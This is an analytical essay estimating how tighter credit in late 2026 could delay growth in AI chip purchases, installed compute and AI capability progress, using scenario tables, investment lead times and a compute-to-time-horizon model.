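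Epoch AI also saw hints of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July. That quarter also ended before the autumn pullback, so its sales cannot show the pullback's effect.

Total capex is an imperfect guide to AI compute. Hyperscaler capex fell slightly in 2023, from $159 billion to $154 billion, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Yet additions of AI compute grew sixfold that year, probably in part because companies moved money from other equipment to AI chips. They have much less money to move now that AI takes up most of their capex.

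Rising component prices, by contrast, make spending grow faster than compute. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to spend $957 billion on capex in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Part of that increase comes from more expensive components. If a credit squeeze reduced orders, component prices might fall and let the remaining buyers get more compute for their money.

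### Which forecasts treat finance as a limit

Older forecasts focused on physical limits. In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether AI scaling could continue through 2030, looking mainly at constraints such as electricity and chip production. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, combined annual growth of 1.35 times in chip efficiency with 1.65 times in chip production. It projected 100 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, without a separate limit for finance. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, there will be about 135 million H100 equivalents by then.

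Epoch AI's later work gives more weight to time and money as limits. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because larger investments take longer to complete. In May 2026 Epoch AI added that total AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year. It calculated that if the leading labs came to use most of the world's compute, they could keep increasing their compute fourfold each year only if capex more than doubled annually. It thought this possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. The size of the economy would therefore limit growth even if lenders were willing to fund it.

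Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its main evidence was nearly $50 billion of debt for Anthropic's computing. About $15.2 billion was for data centers at five sites, and the other $34.5 billion was for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Investors lent $4.5 billion of the TPU debt at 8.5% interest without a guarantee from Broadcom, which helps make the chips. They lent another $24 billion at 5.75% with a guarantee and an earlier claim on repayment.

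Some investors accepted Anthropic's own risk for 2.75 points more interest, but their unguaranteed loan supplied only 13% of the TPU money. Most of the deal depended on Broadcom, and the data centers depended on Google. Epoch AI also wrote before the autumn, when some lenders began to hesitate even over projects with a backstop from Google.

An article in The Information took the opposite view. It covered a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, and called capital rather than compute the primary bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Neoclouds need outside money for most of that, so their executives would notice a shortage of capital long before Amazon's would.

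In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). SemiAnalysis cited tighter financing, slower growth in new revenue at AI labs, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data center capacity. These causes overlap, since slower revenue growth gives lenders a reason to tighten credit, so the cut does not measure the effect of credit alone.

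Stock analysts expect hyperscaler spending to level off. The average forecasts that Vanguard compiled stay at roughly one and a half times the 2026 level from 2027 through 2030. With computation per dollar growing 1.4 times a year, yearly purchases of computing power in 2030 would be about six times those of 2026. If spending instead kept growing 1.7 times a year, they would be 32 times as large. By 2030, the analysts' path would be about two years behind this faster growth, even before any reduction from a credit squeeze.

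### Three credit squeezes

The following cases start from purchases growing 2.38 times a year and change only the spending. The delay is the extra time it takes to reach a given level of purchases. For a permanent loss, it equals

ln(planned purchases ÷ actual purchases) ÷ ln(2.38)

In the mildest case, neoclouds account for 20% of spending and cut their share by 40%, and no other buyers make up the difference. Total purchases fall 8%, and the delay is 0.083 ÷ 0.867 years, or about five weeks.

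In the second case, all spending stays flat for three years. Chips still improve 1.4 times a year, so purchases grow by a factor of 2.7 (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4) instead of 13.5. On the original path, purchases would have reached that level after about 1.2 years, so the industry is about 1.8 years behind.

In the third, spending falls to half of the previous year's level and then grows by a factor of 1.7 a year again. Better chips make up for part of the cut, so purchases fall only to 0.7 times today's level in the first year. Purchases then grow at the old rate, so the industry stays 1.4 years behind.

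The installed stock (all the chips companies already own) changes more slowly than purchases. Epoch AI's figures imply sales of about 13 million H100 equivalents in 2025. If sales grew 2.5 times in 2026, they would reach 33 million and the stock would reach 53 million, or 1.6 times that year's purchases. The table starts from these figures and assumes that companies retire no chips. It shows purchases in the third year as a multiple of 2026 purchases, and the stock as a multiple of its size at the end of 2026.

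| Case | Purchases in year three | Delay in purchases | Stock after three years | Delay in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No squeeze | 13.5 | None | 14.5 | None |
| Neoclouds cut 40% | 12.4 | 5 weeks | 13.4 | Nearly 5 weeks |
| Spending flat for three years | 2.7 | 1.8 years | 4.8 | 1.3 years |
| Spending halves, then grows | 4.0 | 1.4 years | 5.0 | 1.2 years |

Even after three flat years, the world would have nearly five times as much compute as at the start. Retiring every chip sold before 2025 would lower that total by less than 3%.

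### How likely each case is

The neocloud case, with its 40% cut, is closest to what happened in late 2026, when the weakest borrowers had the most trouble. Bloomberg Intelligence reportedly cut its neocloud forecast by the same percentage in December, partly for reasons other than credit. The neoclouds' 20% share of spending is an assumption. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves about 29% for everyone else. The neoclouds' share is probably well below that, because the 29% also includes Chinese companies and AI labs with their own chips. If neoclouds did make up 29% of spending, the same cut would cause a delay of about seven weeks.

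If purchases stay 8% below the original path but grow at the same rate, the industry stays five weeks behind however long the cut lasts. The delay grows only if credit limits lower the growth rate, as in the flat case, where each year without spending growth adds about 0.6 years.

Tighter credit alone would be unlikely to keep spending flat for three years. If operating cash reaches the roughly $880 billion that forecasts imply for 2027, the hyperscalers could raise capex above its 2026 level without borrowing, though they would have nothing left for shareholders. But some of that cash comes from AI labs that rely on investors. A loss of confidence in AI would reduce both the labs' payments and the hyperscalers' willingness to build, which could keep spending flat. Lenders would probably lend less too, but that would not be the main cause.

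The delay in the flat case also depends on how fast chips improve. It is 2.0 years if they improve by a factor of 1.3 a year, which is Epoch AI's figure, and 1.7 years if they improve by the factor of 1.47 that recent sales imply.

The panic of 1873 offers a precedent for a halving. American railroad construction fell by roughly half in the following year, but it took several more years to recover, so this case is optimistic in assuming that growth resumes immediately. The delay would be shorter, at 0.8 years, if companies spent half of what they had planned for the year instead of half of what they spent the year before, because the cut would be smaller.

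### From a loan to a working chip

A refused loan does not reduce compute right away. Epoch AI estimates how long each kind of investment takes.

| Investment | Approximate size | Years to complete |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
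| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

Builders have since become somewhat faster at the largest sites, which now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Even delivered chips take time to install, though by the end of 2025 CoreWeave had cut its usual installation time from three months to weeks. Chipmakers may also record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, so Epoch AI considers total lags of one or two quarters. Because sales are growing fast, these lags greatly affect how much computing power is in use. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been in use with a one-quarter lag and about 12 million with a two-quarter lag.

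A building that a developer could not finance in October 2026 would probably have opened between late 2027 and late 2028. If a neocloud gave up an order for chips that same month, those chips would have started running between about April and October 2027. A credit squeeze should therefore reduce chip sales first and working capacity later. Analysts who look only at how much compute is running could miss the squeeze for a year.

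Signed loans delay the effect further. The lenders for Anthropic's TPUs are paying out their $34.5 billion in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. Epoch AI expected them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The staging protects lenders by keeping the amount they have lent roughly in line with the equipment they could seize. It also gives Anthropic funding that does not depend on whether the bond market is open that month. The autumn pullback therefore gives little reason to lower compute forecasts for early 2027, though forecasts for 2028 depend more on loans that have not yet been signed.

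### When power or chips run out first

A data center needs money, chips and electricity, and the scarcest of the three limits how much companies can build. Suppose that in some year companies have enough money for 12 gigawatts of new capacity, enough chips for 11 and enough electricity for 10. They can complete only 10. If tighter credit leaves them with 8% less money, they can still pay for 11 gigawatts, so they still complete 10. Construction would slow only if lenders withheld more than a sixth of the money.

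Some sites would stop even if the industry as a whole had enough money. Loans and grid connections may go to different developers, and moving either from one developer to another takes time.

A chip shortage would reduce the effect of a credit squeeze in the same way. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Other buyers would probably take the chips a neocloud gave up, so the fall in purchases may be much smaller than 8%. The neocloud case assumes that no other buyer steps in, so its figure of five weeks is closer to an upper estimate for a cut of that size.

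But shortages can end quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the computing power Broadcom shipped doubled, to two million H100 equivalents. If more suppliers expand like this, money will become the scarcest input sooner.

The construction delays that SemiAnalysis cited would affect about as much compute as the neocloud cut. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of data centers held roughly 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. At that ratio, the 5.8 gigawatts of delayed capacity would hold about 5 million, and more with newer chips. The neocloud cut would reduce 2027 purchases by about 6 million. Adding the two losses would count some compute twice, because a neocloud whose building is delayed does not need its chips yet.

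Tight credit could also reduce the supply of chips in the long run. A factory takes four or five years to build, so a chipmaker may not start one if it doubts that customers will be able to pay in 2031. Cheaper chips in 2027 could therefore be followed by a shortage.

### What slower compute does to the leading labs

When growth in world compute slows, the leading labs' compute can still grow faster than the total, because they use only part of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of two labs that start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five.

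AI labs could keep growing through a mild credit squeeze by outbidding other users for compute, but three flat years would be harder. The world's stock of compute would grow 4.8-fold in that time, so labs that started with a fifth of it could grow at most 24-fold, by taking all the rest. That is 2.9-fold a year, well below the fourfold annual growth OpenAI has had. In practice the labs would get far less, because Google and Meta use much of their own compute for advertising and other services.

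Labs also have to raise the money to outbid others. A credit squeeze on Oracle and the neoclouds would directly affect the labs, because they rent from these companies. A lab may find it easier to keep training new models than to serve more customers, but serving fewer customers would reduce the revenue that attracts investors.

### How compute affects progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay more capable AI. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

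In their model, a lab's time horizon, Y, depends on its training compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve when researchers run experiments, which use compute, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much more progress extra experiments bring, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Less compute therefore slows progress twice, once through smaller training runs and again through fewer experiments. Whitfill and colleagues combined this with the steady past growth of both compute and time horizons to get

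growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of (E + C)

where c is a constant. If the growth rate of research compute halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending shows growth slowing from about 2028. Under that forecast, the model projects that an AI agent able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for an 80% success rate is seven years. Harder goals are delayed more because labs reach the easier ones before compute growth slows.

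By the same formula, three years of flat spending would lengthen the doubling time of a lab's time horizon from seven months to about 12, if the lab's research compute slowed in proportion to the world's installed stock. If flat spending went on for much longer, compute growth would approach the 1.4 times a year that better chips provide, and the doubling time would approach 18 months. In the neocloud case, the time horizon would reach each level about five weeks late.

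Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods are nearly the same and only the amount of compute differs. After they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute, a straight line on logarithmic scales fitted the relation between compute and time horizon well, explaining about 95% of the remaining variation. But the gains leveled off slightly at the top of the range, and allowing for that increased the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. Because the estimate depends so much on the shape of the curve, the result is better evidence that a slowdown matters than of how long the delay would be.

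The model also leaves out researchers' labor. Including it makes little difference in the paper's calculation, because halving compute growth still reduces time-horizon growth by about 45%. More importantly, the model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development through better software alone. If AI researchers could find much better algorithms without more computing power, the link between credit and progress would weaken.

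### Evidence of faster algorithms

Progress in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that link. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The world's supply of compute did not start growing seven times as fast that month, so something else must have contributed.

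Better algorithms are one explanation for the acceleration in AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of it, more than absolute compute does. If so, labs could keep making progress during a credit squeeze with the chips they have.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw argues, and then released a model in early 2026 that combined two years of research. It could then use computing power that it had been unable to put to good use before. On this account the sudden jump is partly a delayed effect of earlier spending on compute, and it would not continue at the same rate once OpenAI had caught up.

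Pretraining loss also covers only part of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, so a credit squeeze could slow it even while pretraining became more efficient.

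Older evidence shows steady rather than explosive gains in efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a factor of 3.5 a year for recent models, counting improvements after pretraining, but their margin of error is about 2 to 37.

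Algorithms would have improved even without a credit squeeze, so they can make up for lost compute only by improving faster. After three years of flat spending, the world would have a third of the compute it would otherwise have had. To make up the difference, algorithms that were improving 3.5-fold a year would have to improve about 5-fold a year, with fewer chips available for experiments. The acceleration in OpenAI's loss may be that large, but loss does not convert directly into compute saved. If gw is right about the unused computing power, slower construction would have an effect only after the labs had used that power up.
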